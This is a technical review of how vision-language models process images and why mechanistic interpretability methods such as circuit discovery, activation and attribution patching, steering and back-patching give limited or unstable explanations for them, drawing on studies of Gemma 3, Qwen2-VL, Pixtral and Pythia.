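# Limits of mechanistic interpretability for multimodal models

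## How image-and-text models work and how researchers look inside them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. Training sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, and no programmer writes the resulting procedure. Testing a model from the outside shows only what it answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines mechanistic work as the search for how the model computes that answer. Researchers usually check an explanation by changing something inside the network and measuring what happens to the output.

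Researchers developed most current interpretability methods on models that handle only text. Vision-language models (VLMs) take in both images and text and reply in text. Most VLMs have an ordinary language model at their core, so researchers can run the same tools on them, but whether the tools give trustworthy explanations depends on how the VLM processes an image before it reaches the language model.

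### From a picture to an answer

Suppose a user gives a model a photograph of a cat on a mat and asks, "What animal is on the mat?" In the most common design, the adapter-style VLM, the photograph passes through a vision encoder and a small connecting layer, then enters the language model together with the question. Gemma 3, the open model family that Google DeepMind released in 2025, works this way.

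Gemma 3 first resizes the photograph to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. The vision encoder, a 417-million-parameter network called SigLIP, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The model then averages neighbouring vectors to shrink the grid to 16 by 16, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. A linear projection converts the resulting 256 vectors to the width that the language model uses for words. These vectors, called visual tokens, enter the prompt alongside the text tokens, which are the words and word pieces of the question.

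Every text token comes from a fixed table, which has about 262,000 entries in Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Visual tokens come from the projection, which can produce a vector that matches none of those entries.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the simple version of this design, LLaVA, in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. They took CLIP, an encoder that had learned to match pictures with captions, and connected it to the language model Vicuna through a single matrix W, so that the visual tokens H are W times the encoder's output Z. In the first stage of training, they froze both networks and adjusted only W, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, they trained W and the language model together, using 158,000 examples of instructions and replies for the chatbot version. Vicuna had therefore learned to process language before it received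 any images. The number of visual tokens varies between models. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 makes 576 from one image and expands each from 1,024 numbers to 5,120. The variants in *PaliGemma* (2024) use 256, 1,024 or 4,096, depending on the resolution.

Inside the language model, every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 passes it through 34 layers, and each layer adds to it twice. Attention comes first. An attention head compares a "query" computed at one position with "keys" computed at the positions it can read, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from those positions. An MLP block then transforms each position separately, with no exchange between positions. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the state after layer ℓ as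 a plain sum:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], for k from 1 to ℓ

Here h(0) is the vector that entered the first layer. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can remove one component's contribution from the sum, or replace it with another, and then let the later layers run. At the final position, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, and "cat" should get the highest score. This requires information about the animal to travel from the visual tokens to the last text position, and in this architecture only attention can move it there.

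Cross-attention models, such as Flamingo, keep the image vectors outside the text sequence and add attention layers that let the text positions draw on them. Other models are single networks trained on images and text from the start. In practice, the designs now overlap. Gemma 3's pre-training data already mixed images with text, although its vision encoder stayed frozen. One of its successors, Gemma 4 12B, has no vision encoder and feeds pixel patches straight into the language model, as *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) reports.

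### Features and superposition

Many neurons in a model's MLP blocks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a human. This makes it hard to explain a computation in terms of single neurons. A broader unit is the feature, which is a direction or some other structure in the model's internal states that stands for one concept. For Barez and colleagues, a feature's activity must predict that the concept is present, and changing that activity must change the behaviour connected with the concept.

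For several years the standard explanation of polysemantic neurons was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to understand fully. One of them had only two dimensions to represent five features. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When features are rarely active, they are seldom active together, so it becomes worthwhile to represent more of them, even though they interfere with each other. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one picks up about 0.31 of each neighbour's value. If real networks store features this way, researchers must separate the features in a state before they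 can interpret it. They built sparse autoencoders to do this, which are secondary networks that rewrite a state as a few active features.

Several papers challenged that explanation in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that plain MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what a neuron adds to the output rather than what makes it fire, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, the image classifier containing the field's most famous polysemantic neuron, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes such mixed responses to architectural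 flaws and weak tools. With ordinary architectural improvements, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the general conclusion as a working hypothesis.

Even if the critics are right, VLM researchers gain less than it seems. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues against expecting superposition in those neurons but still expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. Visual tokens are residual-stream vectors, so overlapping directions remain most plausible where the picture enters the language model.

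### Circuits and how to score them

A circuit is a part of the network that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats the whole model as a graph. The nodes are typically attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges are the paths information takes between them. A circuit is a selection of these nodes and edges.

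Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling, or ablating, everything else in the model. They can set a component's output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a standard reference on such experiments, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider averages slightly more principled than zeros because zero has no special meaning inside a network. They consider values from another real input better still because these allow more precise comparisons and tend to keep the model closer to its normal operation.

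Next comes a number for how much of the behaviour survives. For the cat photograph a natural measure m is the logit difference, the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog". The faithfulness of a circuit is then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where "full" means the intact model and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the empty one 0.5, and the circuit on its own 3.3. The full model gains 3.5 over the empty one, the circuit gains 2.8, and 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The circuit accounts for 80% of what the network contributes on this input.

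A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty model, and 1 means that it matches the full one, but scores can fall outside that range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) includes a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48. Scores above 1 arise when the omitted components had been pushing the model away from the right answer. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two aims. One is to find the parts that help performance, for which a higher score is better, and the other is to describe everything the model does, for which the score should be close to 1. The benchmark measures the two separately.

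The faithfulness score also depends on the method of ablation. If a different method left the empty model in the example above at −1.0 and the circuit at 2.0, the same components would score 3.0 / 5.0, or 0.6. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compared small, reasonable-looking variations in the procedure and found that they often changed the score significantly. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of what replaced the ablated parts, and scores from two studies are comparable only if the replacements were similar.

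### Activation patching

Ablation shows that a component matters. To find out what it matters for, researchers swap internal states between two runs that differ in one chosen respect. For the cat photograph, the second picture might show the same scene with a dog on the mat. The researcher runs the model on one picture, the donor run, and saves its internal states. The researcher then runs the model on the other picture, replacing the state at one selected place with the saved one. If the logit difference shifts towards the animal in the donor picture, that place carries information about which animal is in the picture.

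The direction of the swap matters. Here the cat picture is the clean input and the dog picture is the corrupted one.

- **Clean into corrupted (denoising).** A cat state goes into the dog run. If the answer "cat" returns, the state was *sufficient* to restore the behaviour.
- **Corrupted into clean (noising).** A dog state goes into the cat run. If the answer "cat" breaks down, the state was *necessary* to maintain the behaviour.

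A component can pass one test and fail the other, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with two logic gates. With an AND gate, for example, component C might signal "cat" only when A detects pointed ears and B detects whiskers. Restoring A alone in the dog run has no effect, because B still has its dog value, but corrupting A alone in the cat run breaks the answer. A is necessary but not sufficient. With an OR gate, C responds to either signal, so restoring A alone is enough, and corrupting A alone does no harm because B still activates C. An experimenter who patches in only one direction will miss A in one of these two cases.

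Real networks contain such backups. In one well-studied text circuit, some attention heads do little until others fail, then take over part of their work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so a component that contributes a full point of logit difference would appear to contribute only 0.3.

A patching result also concerns only the difference between the two inputs. Swapping a cat for a dog can show where the model distinguishes cats from dogs, but not which components detect animals in general or detect that the answer should be a noun, because those components behave the same way in both runs. An older technique adds random noise to the input instead of using a matched second input. Its results depend heavily on the amount of noise, and with slightly too little, the model still recovers the right answer.

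Exact patching needs a separate run for every place tested. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the residual stream at 256 visual tokens after each of 34 layers comes to 8,704 places for a single pair of pictures, before anyone looks at individual heads or neurons. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. For a component whose state is a in one run and a′ in the other, it takes

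estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (gradient of m with respect to a)

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes for a tiny change in a, and the formula assumes that this rate stays constant from a to a′. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains that two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients, are enough to estimate the effect of every component at once.

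The assumption fails where the score doesn't change linearly along the way. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), most of the error is quadratic, so one more gradient-type calculation can correct much of it. The error is also unevenly spread. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of it to four components in GPT-2, a small text model. Attribution patching is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist components, but any component an argument depends on deserves an exact test.

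### Steering

Patching inserts a state that the model produced on another input, whereas steering pushes a state in a direction the researcher chooses. Steering typically adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the residual stream, so that a state h becomes h + αv. If v stands for "cat", the model should become more likely to answer "cat" whatever the picture contains.

Successful steering is evidence that a direction affects behaviour, but it does not establish that the model relies on that direction alone. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in text models, where a single direction can make a model refuse or comply while other structures that also govern refusal may remain undiscovered. They also warn that a mechanism, whether a direction or a circuit, may not give reliable control over the behaviour even after passing causal tests, and that an intervention that works on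 one model or task may fail on another.

### What a picture makes harder

Two reviews from 2025 assessed how far these methods had been applied to multimodal models. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) thought the methods' core principles could be extended without complex modification, but they found "a substantial gap" between what researchers understood about text-only and multimodal models. Extracting a circuit for a particular task was "still an open problem" for multimodal models, steering relied largely on extra training, and there was no common benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. They left out unified models that both understand and generate images because nobody had yet published mechanistic studies of them.

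The other review, *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, was published as a blog post at the ICLR machine-learning conference. Most of the work it covered used models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters and tools designed for language. Parts of both reviews are already out of date. The ICLR review found no use of sparse autoencoders on VLMs, but *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) trained them on the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has begun to address the lack of work on circuits. The difficulties behind the gap have changed less. They are three problems that also exist for text but get worse with images.

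The first is that a circuit found for one task or model may not hold for another. Much of the interest in circuits rests on the idea that similar features and circuits should recur across tasks and models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls this the universality hypothesis. In text, researchers can test it on inputs that share the same structure. A classic task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 examples of it. The names fall in predictable places, so a circuit can include a step such as "read the second name". In images, a cat may cover three visual tokens in one photograph and eighty in the next, anywhere in the grid, so an explanation tied to token 113 describes only one picture. Image-and-text models also differ more from each other than text models do. The ICLR review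 lists differences in encoders, language models, connectors and training, any of which could explain why a finding from one model does not hold for another.

The second problem is matching internal states to human concepts. With text, researchers start from a known list of tokens, most of which are readable, but there is no equivalent list of the units an encoder should divide an image into. One visual token in Gemma 3 covers a 56-by-56-pixel square, which might contain half an ear, some whiskers and a strip of mat. Lin and colleagues noted that the available methods for describing image states in words mostly dealt with simple concepts such as colour and location. Some of the model's concepts may also have no human name, which Barez and colleagues allow for in their definition of "concept".

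The third problem lies in the experiments themselves. If forty visual tokens carry traces of the cat, replacing one changes almost nothing, because the other thirty-nine still carry them. This is the either-signal case from above, on a large scale. Replacing all 256 tokens at the input amounts to showing the model a different photograph, which reveals little about how it handled the first. A good partner image is also hard to make. Swapping "Mary" for "Alice" changes one word, but swapping a cat for a dog changes fur, outline, size and shadow together, and a patching experiment responds to all of these differences. Deeper in the network, visual and text information mix. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) cites this mixing as the reason text methods are difficult to extend. Once attention has copied part of the picture into the question's positions, an experimenter who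 alters a "text" state also alters some of the picture.

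## The same question asked in text and in a picture

The same model can count the trees in a written list of objects or in a picture of those objects. If a circuit carries over anywhere, it should do so here, because only the form of the input changes. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the two forms in three VLMs to find out why models usually answer more accurately from text than from images.

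### Five tasks in two forms

Each of the five tasks has a text version and a picture version. In the counting task, the model receives seven objects, such as book, tree, book, cup, cup, ball, tree, and must count the trees. In the arithmetic task, the calculation appears as typed text or as black print on a white image. The spatial ordering task uses a description or picture of four coloured objects in a row, and the model must give the colour of one of them, such as the third from the left. For factual recall, the model receives the name or picture of a person or landmark and must give a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. For sentiment analysis, it must say whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

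The models were Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, Mistral's Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. All three are adapter-style VLMs, but Qwen2-VL's language model, unlike Gemma 3's, began as a text-only model. The accuracies that Nikankin and colleagues measured give the following gaps, in percentage points. A positive number means that the model did better with text, a negative one that it did better with pictures:

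| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | +8.4 | −16.8 | +15.9 |
| Arithmetic | +31.6 | +3.0 | +11.5 |
| Spatial ordering | +12.6 | −3.2 | +30.1 |
| Factual recall | +5.4 | +38.4 | +14.2 |
| Sentiment analysis | +4.8 | +28.6 | +6.1 |

Text won in 13 of the 15 pairings. Pixtral was the exception, doing better with pictures in counting and spatial ordering.

To find each circuit, the researchers paired every prompt with a random one that had a different answer. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each attention head and MLP neuron contributed to the logit difference between the two answers, averaging the gradient at five points between the two inputs to make the estimate more accurate. They treated each head or neuron as a separate component at each token position. They added components to the circuit, highest-scoring first, until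 its faithfulness passed 80%, while components outside the circuit took their values from the paired prompt. They used three quarters of the prompts to find the circuit and the rest to score it.

On average, the text circuits contained 7% of a model's components and the picture circuits 15%. Nikankin and colleagues had expected picture circuits to be larger, because an image occupies more token positions and each attention head is counted once per position. Sizes also varied by model and task. Qwen2-VL needed only 1% of its components for typed arithmetic, while Pixtral and Gemma 3 each needed 20% to count objects in a picture.

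### How much the circuits overlap

The researchers divided every prompt, and with it every circuit, into three parts. In the counting task, the *data* positions hold the seven object words in the text version or the visual tokens in the image version. The *query* positions hold the question, "How many 'tree' are in the sequence?" or "in the image?". The *generation* position is the last token, where the model produces its answer. The query and generation positions hold nearly the same text in both versions, so they can be matched one to one. The seven words have no natural match among the image patches, so at the data positions the researchers compared only which heads and neurons appeared, regardless of position.

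The measure of overlap was intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Large circuits overlap more by chance, so the researchers corrected for this with random circuits of the same sizes:

normalised overlap = (IoU − random IoU) / (1 − random IoU)

On average, the text and image versions of a task shared about 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the generation position. Low overlap at the data positions is unsurprising, since words and image patches need different processing. It is more surprising at the query positions, where the model reads the same question in both versions.

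A perfect match is a poor baseline for that figure, though, because circuit discovery may not produce one even when the input stays in one form. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task in text models. Neurons that appeared in at least half of these circuits made up a median of only 3.9% of each circuit. For attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the median was 88.6%. Two attribution methods applied to the same task and model also produced different neuron circuits, with an IoU of just 0.16.

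Nikankin and colleagues averaged their scores over many prompts, which should make a circuit more stable than one taken from a single example. But half of their overlap figure comes from neurons, the level at which Li and Subramani found little consistency. It would help to compare the 12% with the overlap between two circuits found from separate halves of the same text prompts. Without that comparison, the 12% may reflect the instability of the method as well as the change from text to picture.

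Overlap also depends on the size of the unit being compared. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, scored whole attention and MLP sublayers in a factual-recall task. Whether the question named a landmark or showed it, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B relied on early layers at the landmark's tokens and middle-to-late layers at the last token. Neuron-level overlap could still be near zero, since one MLP sublayer contains thousands of neurons and different ones may handle words and pictures. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) reports a much higher overlap, 74.5%, but it compares neurons activated by reasoning problems in two separate models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a text-only mathematics model. A neuron can be active without affecting the answer, so the 74.5% and the 18% measure different things.

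### The swap test

Different components can do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues tested for this by building hybrid circuits. For the query part of the counting task, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take the text circuit and remove its query part.
2. Put in the query part of the picture circuit, meaning the heads and neurons that mattered at the words of the question when the objects came as an image.
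3. Give the model a text prompt, keep only this hybrid circuit intact and ablate everything else.
4. Measure the faithfulness.
5. Do the reverse, with the text query part inside the picture circuit and a picture as input, and average the two scores.

With D, Q and G for the three parts, and subscripts for text and vision, the score is

½ · [F(D_text + Q_vision + G_text, on text) + F(D_vision + Q_text + G_vision, on pictures)]

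The swap changes only which components stay switched on. The researchers then rescaled the score so that 0 matches a circuit with random components in place of the swapped part, and 1 matches the original circuit.

Swapping the query parts or the generation parts reduced faithfulness only slightly, but swapping the data parts reduced it to the random level in every task. The components that read the question and produce the answer are therefore interchangeable between the text and picture versions, while those that process the objects are not.

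Overlap alone could not have revealed this. The overlaps of zero at the data positions and 12% at the query positions both suggest mostly separate components, yet only one of those pairs is interchangeable. A larger overlap can mislead too. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, which accept speech as well as text. In Ultravox, the data parts for speech and text had an overlap above 0.40, but swapping them still reduced performance to nearly the random level.

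The swap result held for speech, but overlap was higher in the two audio models, ranging from 0.54 to 0.68 at the query positions and from 0.66 to 0.89 at the generation position. This may be because a spoken sentence and its transcript contain the same words in the same order, so they resemble each other far more than a picture resembles a list.

### Back-patching

The swap test suggested that the accuracy gap came from the data positions, so Nikankin and colleagues examined the visual tokens there. At each layer, they compared every visual token with the tokens of the matching text prompt and recorded the highest similarity. The average of these values rose with depth but was generally high only in later layers. They argued that this is too late to help, because the positions after the image have already collected the information they use from it.

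If that is right, giving the model the late states earlier should improve its answers. Back-patching does this in two runs, without any training. In the first run, the model processes the picture and question normally, and the researcher saves the states of all the visual tokens at a late layer. In the second run, the researcher replaces the visual tokens' states at an earlier layer with the saved ones, and the model continues from there. For counting in Gemma 3, the best setting moved the states of layers 35 to 37 into layers 4 to 6.

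Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text, but the gains varied by model and task. Pixtral gained 17.8 points in sentiment analysis, where the gap had been 28.6 points, but only 2.4 points in factual recall, where it had been 38.4. Gemma 3 gained 1.5 points in spatial ordering, where the gap had been 30.1. Repeating the operation within a run lowered accuracy for all but one model-task pair, perhaps because the states drifted too far from any that occurred in training.

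Back-patched tokens pass through some layers twice, so the extra computation might have helped by itself. The control was to back-patch the data tokens of the text prompts. This produced a smaller gain than back-patching on pictures in about 79% of cases, but text accuracy often had little room to rise. Gemma 3 scored 99.0% on typed arithmetic and could gain at most one point, whereas it scored 87.5% on the picture version and could gain 12.5 points. The control is therefore weaker evidence than the 79% suggests. In factual recall, where text accuracy had more room to rise, the control outperformed back-patching on pictures in more than half of the settings for both Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3.

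The choice of layers is another weakness. For each model and task, Nikankin and colleagues tried many pairs of source and destination layers, in blocks of one, three or five layers, and reported the best result. The ranges they give allow up to 585 combinations in Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers. They apparently searched even more widely, since the best settings for arithmetic and factual recall took states from around layer 11, outside the stated range. They don't describe testing the best settings on a separate set of questions. Qwen2-VL's 2.1-point gain in sentiment analysis is about five more correct answers on 245 pictures, and the best of several hundred attempts could reach that by luck.

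The gains on VQAv2, a standard benchmark of questions about images, are less likely to be luck. On 3,000 of its questions, accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points for Qwen2-VL, 4.0 for Pixtral and 4.6 for Gemma 3. The smallest gain amounts to 96 more correct answers.

Cho and colleagues ran a cleaner test of back-patching, but on a different problem. They gave audio models a recording and a transcript that contradicted each other and measured how often the answer followed the recording. They chose which layers to patch using 50 examples per task and language, then tested those layers on 100 others. Back-patching the audio tokens raised the share of answers that followed the recording from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox. In Qwen2-Audio, using the same pair of layers for every language and task still helped on average. But Ultravox gained only about two points when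 the voices were natural instead of synthetic. The experiment shows that back-patching can increase one input's influence on the answer relative to another's, which is not quite the same as improving the model's understanding of that input.

### Does the image information come too late?

Back-patching can work even if the explanation for it is wrong. The best support for the timing argument comes from Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*. They blurred, darkened or added noise to photographs until a model gave wrong answers, then restored all the visual tokens to their clean states at one chosen layer. Restoring them in early layers recovered many of the right answers. Beyond a certain depth, which differed among the seven models, restoration recovered less than half as many answers as it did at the language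 model's input. In the five models where they checked, simple decoders could still read relevant information from the visual tokens past that depth, even though the model's answer no longer depended on it.

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue instead that visual tokens are rich in meaning from the start and hardly change. In PaliGemma, which has 18 layers, they replaced the visual tokens' states in layers 15 to 17 with those from layers 2 to 4. The output's divergence from normal was only 0.20 on average, compared with 34.23 when they did the same to the text tokens. If visual states stay the same throughout, back-patching late states into an early layer should achieve nothing.

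The effect may also be small because PaliGemma has mostly finished using the image by layer 15, so almost any replacement there would make little difference. Pasting the same early states into the middle layers had a larger effect, 0.89, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the last token's attention to the image rose slightly near the end of the network, which Shanbhag and colleagues take as a sign that the model retrieves visual information late. Attention weights alone cannot show whether the model still uses the image there, because a head can attend to a token without changing the answer.

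The timing also varies with the task. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, patched states between runs with the same question but different pictures, mainly in Qwen3-VL-4B. When the question was about the relative position of two objects, the relevant information moved from the visual tokens into the words of the question at intermediate layers. After that, changing the visual tokens had no effect, as the timing argument predicts. When the model only had to name an object, the information moved directly from the visual tokens to the last token, in later layers. Late alignment would do less harm there, because the visual tokens still influence the answer.

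The route could change even within one task. When the question was where an object was, the model used the visual tokens directly for simple coloured shapes but relied on the question's words for natural images. Adding a list of permitted answers to the object-naming prompt also shifted the route towards the text. This limits how far the circuits of Nikankin and colleagues generalise. Circuit discovery required each kind of token to be in the same position in every prompt, so they used fixed templates and discarded prompts that did not fit. Of their five tasks, only sentiment analysis listed the possible answers in the question. Some differences between their tasks may therefore come from the wording or the style of picture.

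### The part of the gap that remains

About two thirds of the gap remained after back-patching, and factual recall improved least. In a more detailed study of factual recall, Venhoff and colleagues first asked the model to identify the pictured landmark or person, and discarded the question if the model failed. Nikankin and colleagues did not filter questions this way, so their factual-recall gap includes failures to recognise the picture. Even with the filter, 11 of 14 VLMs recalled facts less accurately from pictures than a text baseline did. The baseline was the language model the VLM was built from or, for VLMs trained on both text and pictures from the start, the same VLM given text.

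Venhoff and colleagues explain this as a two-step problem. When a text model processes the name "Perito Moreno Glacier", the MLP blocks in its early layers retrieve facts about it. A VLM must first identify the glacier from the visual tokens, and if it does so only in the middle layers, those blocks have already run. To test this, they took questions that three LLaVA models had answered wrongly but their original language models had answered correctly. Copying early MLP outputs from the text model into the VLM, at positions chosen with gradients, recovered 35% of the lost accuracy. Copying them to random positions recovered 16%, and back-patching recovered 13%.

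That result does not refute the earlier gains from back-patching, because the LLaVA models are older and the experiment used fixed blocks of eleven layers, whereas Nikankin and colleagues searched for the best short block. It agrees with their findings on factual recall, where the three models gained between 0.3 and 2.4 points. A late visual state may resemble the right words but lack the factual information that the early MLP blocks would have added.

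Requiring a one-word answer may create part of the gap. Nikankin and colleagues required a single word and, when an answer had several tokens, scored components only on the first. A model that can write out its reasoning can name the glacier first. The name then enters the network as text at the first layer, early enough to pass through the blocks it needs. When Venhoff and colleagues prompted models to reason in writing, Pixtral-12B's accuracy on pictures rose from 36% to 48%, slightly above the 45% its text-only counterpart reached with the same kind of prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 28% to 43%, but LLaVA-1.5-7B's fell by one percentage point.

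## Whether one task has one circuit

Nikankin and colleagues compared one text circuit with one picture circuit for each task, which assumes that a task has a single circuit in each form. Two 2026 studies of text models tested that assumption, with seemingly contradictory results. In one, circuits often failed on slightly different versions of their own task, while in the other, circuits that looked different performed the same function.

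### Circuits that fail on a variant of their own task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several variants of each of four standard tasks, 32 in all. The variants kept the rule that links the prompt to the answer but changed the sentence structure, the complexity or the kind of words. A sentence with two names might gain a third, or switch from active to passive. For each variant, the researchers searched for a circuit on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of the model's edges (the connections between components). They then measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a failure when the circuit was less faithful than that variant's own circuit by more than the statistical noise.

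They compared 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name (Mary and John) | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding (which object is in which box) | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Its prompts state which box each object is in, such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", and then ask what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Edge overlap (IoU) fell gradually with distance, from 0.60 to 0.76 between circuits for neighbouring positions to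 0.41 between those for the first and eighth, and so did transfer.

An ordinary circuit search can hide this kind of variety. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic and entity-binding prompts in equal parts and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The two tasks needed different circuits, since the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Yet the circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the separate circuits on their own tasks. Of the edges in the mixture's circuit, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

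The search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit. Standard methods average each edge's score over all the prompts and then pick the highest-scoring edges, so they return one circuit no matter how many mechanisms the prompts involve. High faithfulness is therefore no evidence that a task has only one mechanism.

### Different circuits that do the same work

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied how common the words in a task were, which should not affect the procedure at all. In their main task, the model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control sample that followed natural word frequencies. They searched for circuits three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which are open text models with 70 million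 to 1.4 billion parameters, and so found 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, goes through the edges and removes each one if doing so barely changes the output.

The circuits' structure suggested that they were specialised. Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands in every model, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. But repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches.

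The researchers then tested whether the band-specific edges helped mainly on their own band. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, which they called the universal core, and added the edges found in only one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band those edges came from and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. Edges specialised for one band would have helped the others much less. Activation patching supported the same conclusion. In the four larger models, the answer followed the donor run at least 94% of the time, even when the donor's words came from a different band.

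To check whether the tests could detect specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a table it had memorised in training. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. The original procedure found a clear division this time. Overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. These were four-layer networks built for the purpose, so the procedure might still miss some such divisions in a large pretrained model.

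### Which edges stay on

The result also depends on how strictly the researcher switches off the rest of the model. Imagine a network with three components, A, B and C, in that order, followed by an output. Each component can send its result to every later point, which makes six edges:

- from A: A→B, A→C and A→output
- from B: B→C and B→output
- from C: C→output

Suppose the search selects the chain A→B→C→output, which uses three of the network's six edges. An *edge-level* evaluation keeps the normal values on those three edges and puts values from a corrupted prompt on the other three. A *source-level* evaluation keeps the normal values on all the edges leaving a component if the search selected any of them. The chain includes an edge from each of A, B and C, so all six edges keep their normal values. The evaluation therefore tests the whole network, which gets a perfect score even if the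 answer depends on A→output, an edge the search missed.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the universal core's accuracy was about 0.12 when evaluated at edge level and 0.85 higher at source level. The gap was 0.22 in the smallest Pythia model and greatest in the largest. Source-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost complete.

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that most circuit studies use the looser kind of evaluation. The circuits that Nikankin and colleagues found for text and pictures consist of heads and neurons, and each component in a circuit keeps all its outgoing edges. Their faithfulness scores are evidence about which components are enough, but not about the routes between them. Their swap test also doesn't establish whether information takes the same path through the interchangeable components.

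### What each study varied and measured

The two studies disagree partly because the researchers changed different things. Finding the eighth item in a list may take different steps from finding the first, whereas copying a rare word follows the same rule as copying a common one. The studies agree where their tasks were similar. Rai and colleagues tested continuing a repeated sequence, which is also a copying task, and all nine of those pairs transferred in both directions.

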